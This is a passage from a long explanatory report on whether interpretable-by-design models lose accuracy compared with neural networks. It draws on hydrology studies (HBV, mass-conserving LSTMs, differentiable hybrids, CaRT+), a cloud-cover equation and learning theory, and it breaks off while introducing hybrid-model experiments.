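# The accuracy cost of interpretable-by-design models: evidence from scientific machine learning and its bearing on advanced AI

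## What is an interpretable-by-design model, and how is its accuracy cost measured?

An interpretable-by-design model is a predictive model whose structure its builders fix before training so that people can see how it reaches its outputs. The structure might be a short equation, a few connected stores of water with named parameters (adjustable numbers), or a decision tree with a handful of branches. The usual alternative is a neural network, a very flexible function with thousands to billions of parameters, which training sets by reducing the error on example data. A large network can fit almost any pattern, but inspecting its parameters reveals almost nothing about why it gave a particular answer.

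Researchers have argued for years over whether choosing an interpretable model means accepting worse predictions. Hydrology, climate science and molecular modelling offer unusually direct evidence because scientists in these fields have tested structured models and neural networks on the same data and published the errors. Each test needs an unconstrained model for comparison, which is a flexible model, usually a neural network, without the structure being tested.

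People can also try to understand a model after training it. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish intrinsic, or by-design, methods, which build constraints or domain knowledge into the model itself, from post hoc methods, which analyse a model that already exists. One post hoc tool is the probe, a small second model trained to predict some quantity, such as the mass of a particle jet, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the network may not use it. Post hoc tools do not change the model's predictions, so they do not reduce its accuracy, but their explanations may be wrong. *Improving Explanations* (2026) points out that some of these tools explain a model through a simpler proxy, which may not match what the model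 does. In a by-design model, the readable structure computes the predictions, so any loss of accuracy it causes appears in them.

Researchers disagree about the term "interpretable". *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reviews critics who find it too vague to be useful and who reject the habit of calling linear models interpretable and deep networks uninterpretable. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) notes that a linear model with thousands of coefficients is hard for anyone to understand, and says that authors who claim superior interpretability should justify the claim.

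### Three things a structural constraint can give

A structural constraint (any restriction built into a model's form) can guarantee that the model has a certain property, give its internal variables names and units, or let a person read the whole model. Much of the confusion comes from assuming that every constraint provides the same benefit.

Suppose a network divides rainfall among streamflow, evaporation and storage, and its last step rescales the three outputs so that they always add up to the rain that fell. The model then conserves mass for every input, including inputs unlike its training data, but the thousands of parameters before that step are no less opaque.

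Some interpretable-by-design models also name their internal variables. A hydrological model, for example, may have a variable labelled soil moisture, in millimetres, that rises with rain and falls as water drains. A scientist can plot it and compare it with readings from a sensor in the ground. But a neural network may still set the drainage rate, and if the model is trained only to predict streamflow, the variable need not match real soil moisture, so scientists have to test the match separately.

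Another kind of model is one that a person can read in full. *Distilling Machine Learning's Added Value* (Beucler, Grundner and colleagues, 2024) presents a ten-parameter equation that predicts how much of a patch of sky is cloudy. Anyone with the equation can calculate an output by hand or see how it changes as the air gets drier. Such an equation can be readable and still return an impossible cloud fraction, so the researchers had to clip the results of their equations to the range from zero to one.

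So a model can guarantee a property without having named variables or being readable as a whole. Gambhir and colleagues make a similar point about physics-informed networks. The built-in physics can guarantee a symmetry, but these models remain harder to read than a simple formula with a few parameters because they still rely on flexible networks. The scientific evidence mixes results on guaranteed properties, named variables and readable models. A finding that enforcing conservation of mass does not reduce accuracy provides very little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a ten-parameter equation.

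### Where an accuracy cost comes from

The accuracy cost of interpretability is a difference between two test errors, that is, errors on examples that the modellers kept out of training:

accuracy cost = test error of the best interpretable model − test error of the best unconstrained model

The interpretable model and the model it is compared with must have the same inputs, training data and test. The accuracy cost is positive if the interpretable model predicts worse and negative if it predicts better.

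How could a restriction improve predictions? Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, answer with standard learning theory. They do not try to define interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked, within a large set of candidate models, a subset that counts as interpretable, and they ask what happens when training may choose only from the subset. Their analysis concerns classification, but the logic is general. The error of a trained model splits into two parts:

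- *Approximation error* is the error of the best model in the set, the one that training would pick with unlimited data.
- *Estimation error* is the extra error that arises because training has only a finite, noisy sample and picks a model that partly fits the noise.

Shrinking the set of models can never reduce the approximation error, because the best model in a subset is at most as good as the best model in the whole set. It tends to reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit noise. For classifiers, the theory caps the estimation error at roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d is the set's capacity, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of points that the models in the set can label in every possible way). The accuracy cost is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error, so it can be positive or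 negative.

Suppose that the measurements carry random noise with a variance of 1, so no model can have a mean squared error below 1 on fresh measurements. One analyst fits a straight line, which has two parameters, and another fits a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten. For least-squares fits like these, the average estimation error at the measured positions is the number of parameters divided by the number of points. With 20 points, that is 0.1 for the line and 0.5 for the polynomial. The true relationship could be exactly straight, or bent just enough that even the best line misses it by 0.1 in mean squared error while the polynomial can match it exactly.

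| True relation | Points | Error of the line | Error of the flexible curve | Accuracy cost of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 20 | 1.100 | 1.500 | −0.400 |
| Straight | 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.010 | −0.008 |
| Slightly bent | 20 | 1.200 | 1.500 | −0.300 |
| Slightly bent | 1,000 | 1.102 | 1.010 | +0.092 |

When the true relationship is linear, the straight-line model is more accurate than the other model at every sample size, though its advantage shrinks as the sample grows. A curved relationship makes the line a false constraint, but the line is still comfortably more accurate with 20 points. The two models are equally accurate at 80 points. Beyond that, the line's accuracy cost rises towards 0.1 and stays there, even with more data. An accuracy cost therefore applies to a particular amount of data, and a study with few examples can make a false constraint appear to have no accuracy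 cost.

Symmetries, which are important in molecular modelling, follow the same pattern. Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, study models with built-in equivariance, meaning that transforming the input, for example by rotating it, transforms the output in a matching way. Their bound on the gap between training error and true error shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. A symmetry in effect subtracts its own dimension from d. Rotations in space have dimension three, so for six-dimensional data the rate improves from n^(−1/6) to n^(−1/3). With a million examples, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.01. These are worst-case bounds, not predictions of a real network's error. They also cover data that obey the symmetry only partly, which Petrache and Trivedi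 think is the normal case. Imposing more symmetry on such data keeps lowering the estimation error but worsens the guarantee on approximation error, so the total bound has a single minimum at an intermediate amount of symmetry.

### Searching for a good structure, and the Pareto front

All of this assumes that someone can find the best model in the interpretable set, which can be hard even when the model exists. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three conditions joined by "or", where each condition is a list of yes-or-no facts joined by "and". People can read such a rule easily, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find a good one from data. An efficient algorithm does exist if the learner may write the same rule in another form, as a long list of three-part clauses joined by "and". With only 20 input variables,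 there are 64,000 possible clauses, and people can no longer read the rule easily. Search can also be difficult in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) finds that a more thorough search method produces much sparser decision trees than the ordinary method but needs up to a hundred times as much computing time.

The cloud equation shows that the measured accuracy loss depends on how thoroughly researchers search for a good interpretable model. Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes tens of kilometres wide and need a rule for how much of each box is cloudy. Beucler and colleagues tested such rules against simulations fine enough to represent individual storms. The existing rule in one German climate model has eight adjustable parameters, and its root-mean-square error was as high as 25% even after retuning. A neural network with 9,345 parameters reduced the error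 to 8.5%. Comparing only these two would have greatly overstated the accuracy lost to interpretability, because the existing rule was a poor one. Even a linear formula using humidity and temperature, with only three parameters, was more accurate. The researchers then used neural networks to identify the five most informative inputs and applied symbolic regression, an automated search for short equations that fit data, to them. The search produced more than 500 equations. They kept nine, and the best of these, with ten parameters, rivals the deep-learning models.

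Plotting every candidate's complexity against its error makes this kind of comparison much easier to judge. A model lies on the *Pareto front* if no other model is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on one. Along the front, greater accuracy always requires greater complexity. The eight-parameter cloud rule is off the front because the three-parameter formula is both simpler and more accurate. The accuracy cost is the error of the most complex model that a person can still follow, minus the error of the most accurate model on the front. Readers who disagree about how complex a model can be before it becomes unreadable will get different costs from the same plot.

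The front has two weaknesses as a measure of accuracy cost. First, Beucler and colleagues distinguish the true front, which nobody can compute in general, from the empirical one, which contains only the models that somebody has tried. Any measured cost is therefore provisional, because a better equation would lower it and a better network would raise it. Second, the horizontal axis usually shows the number of parameters, which is only a crude measure of readability. For example, one of the short polynomial formulas for cloud cover contains a term that multiplies cloud ice by cloud water. The researchers concluded that this term mostly corrects for errors elsewhere in the formula, even though it looks like a statement about physics.

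### What a fair comparison requires

Since the cost is a difference between two numbers, carelessness on either side distorts it.

The two models being compared need the same inputs. In the cloud study, a larger kind of network reached an error of 6%, but it used data from the whole column of air at once, whereas the short equation uses only one level and its immediate surroundings. The difference between their errors would therefore reflect the extra information as well as any accuracy lost to interpretability.

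Both models also need equal tuning. A network's accuracy depends on settings such as its width and depth, so a researcher who spends months tuning one model and an afternoon tuning the other will usually find the first more accurate. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited papers that apply machine learning to environmental research. Only 19.6% of them used a formal method to choose these settings, and another 25.7% used trial and error. No comparison with another machine-learning method appeared in 37.8% of the papers.

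The measured accuracy gap also depends on chance, because training starts from random parameter values and the same network trained twice gives two different errors. Jakeman and colleagues ask researchers to vary the random seed, the number that fixes those starting values, and to report the spread in error. A gap smaller than that spread is weak evidence of a real difference. Single models should also be compared with single models, because averaging the predictions of ten networks trained from different seeds cancels part of their individual error. A ten-network average will therefore tend to beat a single equation by a margin that partly reflects the averaging.

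The most careful count of how often published comparisons meet standards like these comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers. They set two rules. A paper must compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster if its user accepts a coarser answer, and the standard solver must be efficient for the problem. Of the 82 papers that made a comparison, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, and 60 of those 76 (79%) broke at least one rule. Only 14 had a baseline that McGreivy and Hakim judged strong, and these tended to report smaller gains.

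They also reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and in seven the standard solver did better. One network originally reported as 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. Another, the heavily cited Fourier neural operator, was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of about a thousand.

Unreported results make the problem worse. Among 232 abstracts in the wider field that reported results, 94.8% mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also examined the abstracts of 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of these abstracts compared speeds, versus 80% of the abstracts from the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard solvers.

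The 79% figure depends partly on the reviewers' judgement. When the two reviewers wrote to the papers' authors, they received 15 replies. Seven agreed with the assessment, six disagreed, and the reviewers changed six entries as a result. The review also stops at April 2023, leaves out weather and climate, and measures speed but not readability, so its 79% rate shouldn't be applied to hydrology or chemistry. The incentive to choose a weak baseline does apply there, because authors choose the baseline that their own method has to beat. In the reviewed papers, the new method was a neural network and the weak baseline was a conventional solver. Researchers introducing an interpretable model have the opposite incentive, to compare it with a poorly tuned network, which would make the accuracy cost look smaller than it is.

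### The two claims

*Improving Explanations* calls the existence of a trade-off "contentious in the literature", and the literature does contain two incompatible positions.

One view is that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. Gambhir and colleagues describe a fundamental loss of expressivity, the range of functions a model can represent. In their account, readable models can capture only simple patterns, but many things worth predicting are complicated. They advise scientists to choose the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the task.

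The other holds that interpretability usually need not reduce accuracy if people look hard enough for a good structure. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is its best-known advocate. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) presents a strong version, calling the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and offering a general theory for designing models that avoid it.

Both positions are claims about what usually happens, so a single striking example settles neither. In any one comparison, the interpretable model may be much less accurate than the network only because nobody has yet found the right equation, or equally accurate because nobody tuned the network.

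## How close do structured hydrological models come to neural networks?

Daily river flow is a good first test of the accuracy cost, because many research groups have tried to predict it using the same public data. Every river gauge has a catchment, the area of land that drains to it. The task is to predict how much water passes the gauge each day from the weather up to that day and fixed facts about the land, such as its slope, soil, geology and forest cover. The weather data usually include precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, an estimate of how much water the air could take up if the ground were wet.

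River flow is hard to predict because it depends on past weather as well as current weather. Rain mostly soaks into dry soil but runs off quickly when the soil is already wet. Snow can lie for months before it melts, and groundwater can take years to drain. A good model therefore has to carry some record of past weather from one day to the next.

Most of the comparisons use the CAMELS dataset (Catchment Attributes and Meteorology for Large-sample Studies). The US version covers 671 catchments of 4 to 25,000 square kilometres with relatively few dams and reservoirs, and has roughly 30 years of daily weather data (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021, *MC-LSTM*). Britain and Australia have their own versions.

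The usual score is the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted flow − observed flow)² / Σ(observed flow − mean observed flow)²

Both sums run over the days of the test period. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the river's mean flow scores 0. Suppose a river's flow on four days is 1, 1, 2 and 8 millimetres (the volume of water divided by the catchment's area), and a model predicts 1, 2, 2 and 6. The squared errors add up to 5 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 34, so the NSE is 1 − 5/34, or about 0.85. The fourth day, a flood, contributes 4 of the 5 and 25 of the 34, so the score depends mostly on high flows.

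The quantity 1 − NSE is the share of the variation in flow that a model leaves unexplained. Because a higher NSE is better, the accuracy cost is now the unconstrained model's score minus the interpretable model's. Studies usually report the median score across catchments, which a few very low scores barely affect.

### The neural network and the bucket model

Hydrology's standard unconstrained model is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It keeps a list of numbers called memory cells, often 256 of them, and updates them every day:

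new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × new information

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the day's weather, the catchment's attributes and its own previous output. A third gate controls how much of each cell reaches the final layer, which converts the result into a flow. An LSTM of this size has about 300,000 trained weights. The design does not tie any cell to a quantity of water, so a cell's value may rise on a dry day. One network usually models hundreds of catchments, and the attributes let it behave differently in each.

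Conceptual models, which are much older, represent a catchment as a few connected water stores with named parameters. Hydrologists often call them bucket models. One of the best known is HBV, which dates from the 1970s. The version in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) has five stores: the snowpack, liquid water held in the snow, the soil, and an upper and a lower underground zone.

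The soil store has a simple daily balance:

change in soil water = rain and snowmelt − water passed on towards the river − evaporation

The soil passes on a fraction (S/FC)^β of the rain, where S is the water it currently holds, FC is the most it can hold, and β is a parameter that sets how sharply runoff rises with wetness. Evaporation equals the potential rate when S is above a threshold and falls in proportion to S below it.

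As an example, suppose a soil can hold 200 mm of water and starts with 100 mm, with β = 2 and an evaporation threshold of 160 mm. On the first day, 20 mm of rain falls and the potential evaporation is 2 mm. The soil passes on (100/200)² = 25% of the rain as runoff, or 5 mm, and loses 100/160 of the potential evaporation, or 1.25 mm. It ends the day with 100 + 20 − 5 − 1.25 = 113.75 mm. With the same weather on the second day, the wetter soil passes on 32% of the rain, or 6.47 mm, loses 1.42 mm to evaporation and ends at 125.86 mm. The same rain therefore produces nearly 30% more runoff on the second day. On both days, runoff, evaporation and the increase in stored water add up to the 20 mm of rain.

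The underground zones release this water to the river at different speeds, and a final step spreads each day's release over the following days. Anyone with the parameter values can do the whole calculation in a spreadsheet.

Structured hydrological models used to be much less accurate than neural networks. Hoedt and colleagues collected predictions for 447 US catchments from research groups experienced with each conventional model. The best predictions came from averaging 100 HBV models fitted separately to each catchment, which gave a median NSE of 0.676. An average of ten LSTMs scored 0.763. The HBV average therefore left 37% more of the variation unexplained (0.324 against 0.237).

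### Fixing only the water balance

An LSTM can create or destroy water, which no catchment can do. The mass-conserving LSTM, or MC-LSTM, of Hoedt and colleagues removes that freedom and leaves most of the rest. Each of its 64 memory cells holds an amount of water, and each day has three steps:

1. A redistribution matrix moves water between cells. The shares leaving any one cell (including the share that stays) add up to one.
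2. An input gate divides the day's precipitation among the cells, again in shares that add up to one.
3. An output gate releases a fraction of each cell's water and subtracts it from the cell.

Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm, and 8 mm of rain falls. Redistribution moves a tenth of the first cell's water into the second, leaving 27 and 13 mm. The input gate sends 6 mm of the rain to the first cell and 2 mm to the second, making 33 and 15 mm. Output gates of 0.1 and 0.2 then release 3.3 mm from the first cell and 3.0 mm from the second. The 6.3 mm released and the 41.7 mm left add up to 48 mm, the original 40 mm plus the 8 mm of rain.

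Trained weights still set every gate and every entry of the matrix, and the cells are not labelled. In one catchment, the sum of four cells closely followed the output of an established snow model, although the training data contained no snow measurements. The researchers had to search for those cells after training, as they would have in an ordinary LSTM.

The single MC-LSTM had a median NSE of 0.726, against 0.737 for a single LSTM with the same inputs, and scores varied by only about 0.003 between repeated training runs. The constraint left about 4% more variation unexplained. Averaging ten models of each type widened the gap, to 0.744 against 0.763. The MC-LSTM average was better on the highest 2% of flows, underestimating them by 14.7% in the median catchment, compared with 15.7% for the LSTM average.

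The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Much of the rain that falls on a catchment evaporates or sinks into deep groundwater and never reaches the gauge. To allow for this, Hoedt and colleagues let one cell release water that does not count towards streamflow. This "trash cell" improved the predictions, but it also lets the model discard as much water as helps it fit the training data. Conservation therefore only stops the model from producing more water than it received.

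Requiring a model to conserve mass can reduce its accuracy when the rainfall data are wrong. If a storm drops 40 mm on a catchment but the records show 20 mm, the river may rise more than the recorded rain would explain. An LSTM can learn that recorded storms in this area tend to be too small and predict a larger rise. A mass-conserving model can only match that rise by taking the missing water from its stores, which may then be too empty for the next storm.

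In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested whether conservation of mass explains the advantage of neural networks. They used two weather datasets with different long-term precipitation totals, so at least one must be biased. In the preprint, they concluded that enforcing conservation of mass appears to reduce accuracy, and that deep learning models learn to compensate for errors that vary by place and time. But the effect explained only a small part of the gap between neural networks and conceptual models. Most of HBV's disadvantage must therefore have another source, such as the stores and equations its designers chose or the way modellers set its parameters.

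### Training a network inside a conceptual model

Feng and colleagues kept most of HBV's equations but changed how its parameters are set. Their model is a hybrid, meaning that a neural network supplies parameters or parts of a physical model and the two are trained together. Hydrologists also call such a model differentiable, because its software can calculate how a small change in any parameter of the physical equations would change the predicted flow. Training can then pass the error at the river gauge back through HBV's equations to adjust the network's weights.

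An LSTM takes the weather and 35 catchment attributes as input and outputs HBV's parameters. The network learns parameter values that produce accurate streamflow predictions, so no one has to measure the correct values. The researchers also added a parameter to the evaporation equation. In their most accurate versions, one or two parameters change from day to day.

On all 671 US catchments, with the Daymet weather dataset, the hybrid had a median NSE of 0.732 and the LSTM had 0.748. The 0.016 gap is easier to judge as a share of the remaining error. The hybrid left 0.268 of the variation unexplained and the LSTM left 0.252, so the hybrid's unexplained share was about 6% larger. Because NSE uses squared errors, this corresponds to a typical error about 3% larger.

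With another weather dataset, NLDAS, the hybrid scored 0.715 and the LSTM 0.72. The original HBV equations with network-supplied parameters scored 0.628 on the same data, leaving a third more variation unexplained than the LSTM. Good parameter values alone therefore did not make the original equations as accurate as the LSTM.

HBV's equations accept only precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation, while the LSTM also used solar radiation, vapour pressure and day length. This extra information may explain some of the remaining gap. But an LSTM can use any relevant variable it is given, and HBV's structure rules most of them out, so restricting the LSTM to HBV's inputs would hide a real advantage.

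The hybrid is slightly less accurate than a streamflow LSTM, but it also estimates soil water, groundwater, snow and evaporation, which the LSTM does not. Its evaporation estimates had a median correlation of 0.85 with a satellite-based product that the researchers had not used in training. They did not treat that product as the truth, because it is also a model's output.

The readability of the hybrid is harder to defend. As Xia (2026) points out in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, the hybrid runs sixteen copies of HBV in parallel, each with its own parameters, and averages their predictions of flow. Each copy has 13 parameters, apart from those of the final smoothing step, so a catchment needs about 200 values. Xia attributes most of the improvement to the averaging. In one later experiment by other researchers, a single copy scored 0.63 and sixteen copies scored 0.71, even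 with parameters that stayed constant over time. Letting parameters vary by day adds only about 0.02. The hybrid's value for soil wetness is also an average over the sixteen copies, and HBV's equations do not hold for that average. Runoff rises faster than in proportion to wetness, so a catchment that is half wet and half dry produces more runoff than an evenly moist one with the same average wetness.

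### Building from small water-conserving units

Instead of attaching a large network to an existing model, some hydrologists assemble small models from trainable units. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling*, use a unit called the mass-conserving perceptron. It is a single water store with this balance:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − measured outflow − unmeasured loss

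For a soil store, precipitation would be the inflow, streamflow the measured outflow and evaporation the unmeasured loss. The modeller chooses the stores and the connections between them, and training fits the gates that determine how much water leaves each store. The resulting model resembles an MC-LSTM in which each cell is a named store with a fixed position in the structure, or HBV with flexible curves instead of fixed formulas.

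Wang and colleagues trained a separate model of this kind for each of 513 US catchments. They varied the number of stores and pathways, and used a version of the unit that represents the snowpack, which matters in the 360 catchments they classed as snowy. They found that the appropriate complexity depends on the local climate and landscape, and that the models can perform comparably to LSTMs.

"Comparable" is an imprecise description when the gaps between models are only 0.01 or 0.02 NSE. Choosing a separate structure for each catchment also gives the modeller flexibility that a single shared model lacks. An experiment that uses one structure for every catchment and compares it with LSTMs on identical inputs is more useful for measuring the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

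### CaRT+ and its three laws

Xia published that experiment in November 2026. It tests whether one small set of equations, with parameters that never change over time, can predict flow as accurately as a neural network. The resulting model, CaRT+, satisfies three laws that Xia derives from physics.

*Conservation* means that water leaves one store only by entering another or crossing the catchment's boundary. *Dissipation* means that water flows only from higher to lower potential, as when it runs downhill. GR4J, a widely used French model, breaks the dissipation rule because its exchange with neighbouring groundwater can bring in more water as the store gets fuller. Xia removed that possibility.

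In *aggregation*, a modeller replaces a varied landscape with a few average stores. Suppose one of two equal patches of land holds 20% more water than average and the other 20% less, and outflow rises with the fifth power of storage. Together they release 41% more water than two patches that both hold the average amount. A single store cannot reproduce this because it represents only the average. The unevenness depends on earlier weather, so the model needs extra variables that carry information about that weather but do not represent stored water.

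These laws permit four kinds of change to a model. A modeller may split a store, add a connection, change the formula for a flow, or let another variable strengthen or weaken a flow. Xia began with a model called CaRT, which has 11 parameters per catchment, and improved it in rounds. In each round, Xia looked for a consistent error in the predictions, found a possible cause in the hydrological literature, turned it into one of the permitted changes and retrained the model. Xia kept a change if it improved overall accuracy on a separate development period, or if it improved accuracy for some types of catchment without reducing overall accuracy.

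AI agents (Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI) ran the loop under Xia's instructions and could turn a diagnosed error into a trained candidate model within hours. Xia often redirected them. Costa Beck, a stream in northern England, prompted one change. It carries more water than falls on its catchment because groundwater flows in from beyond the surface divide. CaRT could not account for the extra water, so the revised model allows a steady inflow from outside the catchment. The group of changes that includes this inflow raises the NSE at Costa Beck from −4.2 to 0.33.

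The finished model has 14 state variables. Eleven are water stores: five snow bands at different elevations, a surface layer, the root zone, a wet zone beside the stream, surface hollows, a fast-draining store and groundwater. The other three track hillslope wetness, near-surface wetness and the seasonal activity of vegetation. Each catchment has 35 parameters of its own, and seven further constants apply to a whole national dataset. The daily calculation uses no neural network.

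Xia trained every model on 1989–2008, used 2009–2010 to choose which version of each trained model to keep, and tested on 2011–2019. The models had the same three weather variables and catchment attributes. Xia compared the structured models with a standard LSTM, which runs continuously through the record, and an entity-aware LSTM, in which only the catchment's attributes control the input gate. The scores below are median NSEs for single models in catchments whose flow records were available for training.

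| Model | Britain (602 catchments) | US (593) | Australia (505) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 |
| Differentiable HBV | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| CaRT | 0.845 | 0.723 | 0.750 |
| CaRT+ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Standard LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.862 | 0.754 | 0.753 |

CaRT+ is slightly behind the standard LSTM in Britain and ahead of both LSTMs in the US and Australia. Comparing models catchment by catchment gives smaller differences than subtracting the medians. In the median catchment, CaRT+ trails the standard LSTM by 0.004 in Britain and leads it by 0.008 in the US and 0.009 in Australia.

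The Australian result is the most persuasive because Xia added those catchments only after fixing the model's structure, and many of them are much drier than any in the British or US data. The timing matters because a long search through possible structures can fit quirks of the data used to judge them. Xia discloses that the snow store for Britain was first added to the model after results from the test years were known, though a later check on the development data supported it.

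CaRT+ went through many rounds of revision, while the entity-aware LSTM kept the settings of an earlier paper except for the length of its input sequences. More tuning might have raised the LSTM scores. But the standard LSTM's 0.751 in the US is close to the 0.748 that Feng and colleagues obtained with an earlier version of the same weather data and different test years, so it does not look like a weak baseline. The comparison may have disadvantaged the differentiable HBV more. It scored 0.713 in Xia's reimplementation and 0.732 in the original study, although changes in the test years, training objective and evaporation data could account for the difference.

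### Averages of several models

The LSTMs regain the lead when Xia averages the predictions of three training runs. The average of three standard LSTMs scores 0.879 in Britain, against 0.866 for the average of three CaRT+ models. The corresponding scores are 0.781 and 0.774 in the US, and 0.788 and 0.784 in Australia. Catchment by catchment, the LSTM advantage is about 0.01 in all three countries.

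Averaging helps only to the extent that the models' predictions differ. Three LSTMs trained from different random starting values give quite different predictions, especially for floods. The predictions of three CaRT+ models have only about a quarter as much spread, because the fixed equations limit how far the trained models can diverge. In the median US catchment, averaging raised the standard LSTM's NSE by 0.027 and that of CaRT+ by 0.006.

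Comparing single models isolates the effect of the structure. But a flood agency that can train one LSTM can usually train three, so comparing the averages is a better guide to the accuracy it would lose by choosing CaRT+.

CaRT+ also has a weakness at low flows, which matter during droughts, that is hard to see from NSE. When Xia calculated NSE on the logarithm of flow, which gives dry periods more weight, the standard LSTM led by 0.013 in Britain and 0.017 in the US. CaRT+ overestimated the volume of low flows in the US by 30%, compared with 17% for the standard LSTM and 45% for the entity-aware one. In 21 US catchments, CaRT+ also did worse than predicting the mean flow would have, compared with 17 and 13 catchments for the LSTMs. In US and Australian catchments that Xia left out of training altogether, CaRT+ lost more accuracy than the LSTMs.

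### How readable are 35 parameters?

An interpretable model that matches a neural network may have become nearly as complicated. CaRT+ has about three times as many parameters per catchment as CaRT. Xia sorted the additions into five groups, then removed one group at a time and retrained the model to find out which mattered.

| Group removed | Loss of NSE, Britain | Loss of NSE, US |
|---|---|---|
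| How rain becomes runoff | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| How fast-moving water reaches the river | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Vegetation and evaporation | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Exchange with land outside the catchment | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Energy for melting snow | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The most valuable group differs between the two countries. In US catchments fed mainly by rain, CaRT predicted too little flow in spring and too much in autumn, an error that followed the growth and dying back of plants. Adding a vegetation variable and letting plants draw on groundwater account for about half of the total US improvement over CaRT. The exchange and snowmelt groups don't improve accuracy in the median catchment, though one of them makes a large difference in Costa Beck, an unusual river. Dropping both would remove only three of the 35 parameters, so most of the model's complexity contributes to its accuracy.

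For any one catchment, a hydrologist can list the 35 values, follow a storm through the eleven stores and see which one produced a flood. Most parameters have a physical meaning, such as a storage capacity in millimetres or a draining time in days. But few people could predict the effect of changing a parameter without running the model. Hillslope wetness, for example, influences both how quickly the fast-draining store empties and how much runoff bypasses it, and its effect depends on soil moisture and groundwater. CaRT+ is therefore much easier to inspect than an LSTM, but nobody can understand it at a glance, as they can the ten-parameter cloud equation of Beucler and colleagues.

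One step in the process is still a neural network. It takes up to 27 catchment attributes and outputs the 35 parameters, once per catchment. With three hidden layers of 128 units, it has about 40,000 weights. A hydrologist can see that a catchment has a soil capacity of, say, 150 mm and work out what follows from that, but cannot easily see why the network produced that value. This may not matter to someone who wants to understand a particular flood, but a planner who wants to know how felling a forest would change the river would have to rely on that opaque step.

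The tests show that equations of this form are sufficient to predict daily streamflow, but Xia does not claim that the named processes are real. Checking whether the soil store behaves like actual soil would require measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation, as well as independent estimates of the parameters. The average relationships in the aggregation law also depend on the weather of the training period, so a lasting change in climate or land use could make them wrong.

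### The shrinking gap

Xia tested old and new structures under one protocol, so the results show how much the measured accuracy cost depends on the structure. The next table converts the median scores into extra unexplained variation, relative to the better LSTM in each country. A negative number means that the structured model left less variation unexplained than that LSTM.

| Structured model | Britain | US | Australia |
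|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | +34% | +26% | +23% |
| Differentiable HBV | +28% | +17% | +6% |
| CaRT | +18% | +13% | +5% |
| CaRT+ | +5% | −4% | −7% |
| CaRT+, averages of three models | +11% | +3% | +2% |

HBV leaves a quarter to a third more of the variation unexplained than an LSTM does. Most of that gap is specific to HBV, so comparing only these two models would overstate the accuracy lost by using readable equations. CaRT is a particularly clear example. It has 11 parameters per catchment to HBV's 15 and is more accurate in all three countries, which means that HBV, like the old cloud rule, was off the Pareto front.

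The LSTMs helped with the search even though none of their equations ended up in CaRT+. Their scores showed that ordinary weather data contained enough information for much better predictions, which gave modellers a reason to keep looking and a target for accuracy. This target has changed very little in these studies because every unconstrained model in them is an LSTM, a design from 1997. A more accurate kind of network trained on the same data would reopen the accuracy gap.

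## When a structured model matches a neural network, is the structure doing the work?

The differentiable HBV and CaRT+ both come close to an LSTM's accuracy, but this is better evidence for CaRT+'s equations than for HBV's. CaRT+ keeps its parameters fixed over time, so its equations alone convert the weather into a flow prediction. In the most accurate versions of the differentiable HBV, a neural network changes one or two parameters every day. A network that can vary the parameters freely enough can determine most of the prediction while every physical equation still holds.

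The simplest conceptual model has a single store, which holds an amount of water S and releases S/k each day. Suppose it holds 100 mm. With k fixed at 50, it must release 2 mm today and, if no rain falls, 1.96 mm tomorrow. If a network can instead choose any k from 1 to 500 each day, the store can release anything from 0.2 to 100 mm today. To predict a flood of 20 mm, the network sets k to 5. The store still loses exactly the water that the river gains, but the equation has contributed almost nothing, because choosing the right k requires already knowing the flow. The main remaining limit is that the store cannot release more water than it has received.

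When Feng and colleagues introduced their hybrid, they warned that too many time-varying parameters might turn it into a variant of the LSTM with little hydrological meaning.

### A nonsensical model that predicts well

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, tested the warning by damaging the physical part of a hybrid model. They used 669 British catchments, trained the networks on 1980–1997 and scored them on 1998–2008. In each hybrid, an LSTM received three weather variables and 22 catchment attributes. Each day it produced a new value for every parameter of a conceptual model, which then calculated the flow.

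They tried three conceptual models:

- The realistic one, called SHM, is a slightly altered HBV with five stores and eight parameters.
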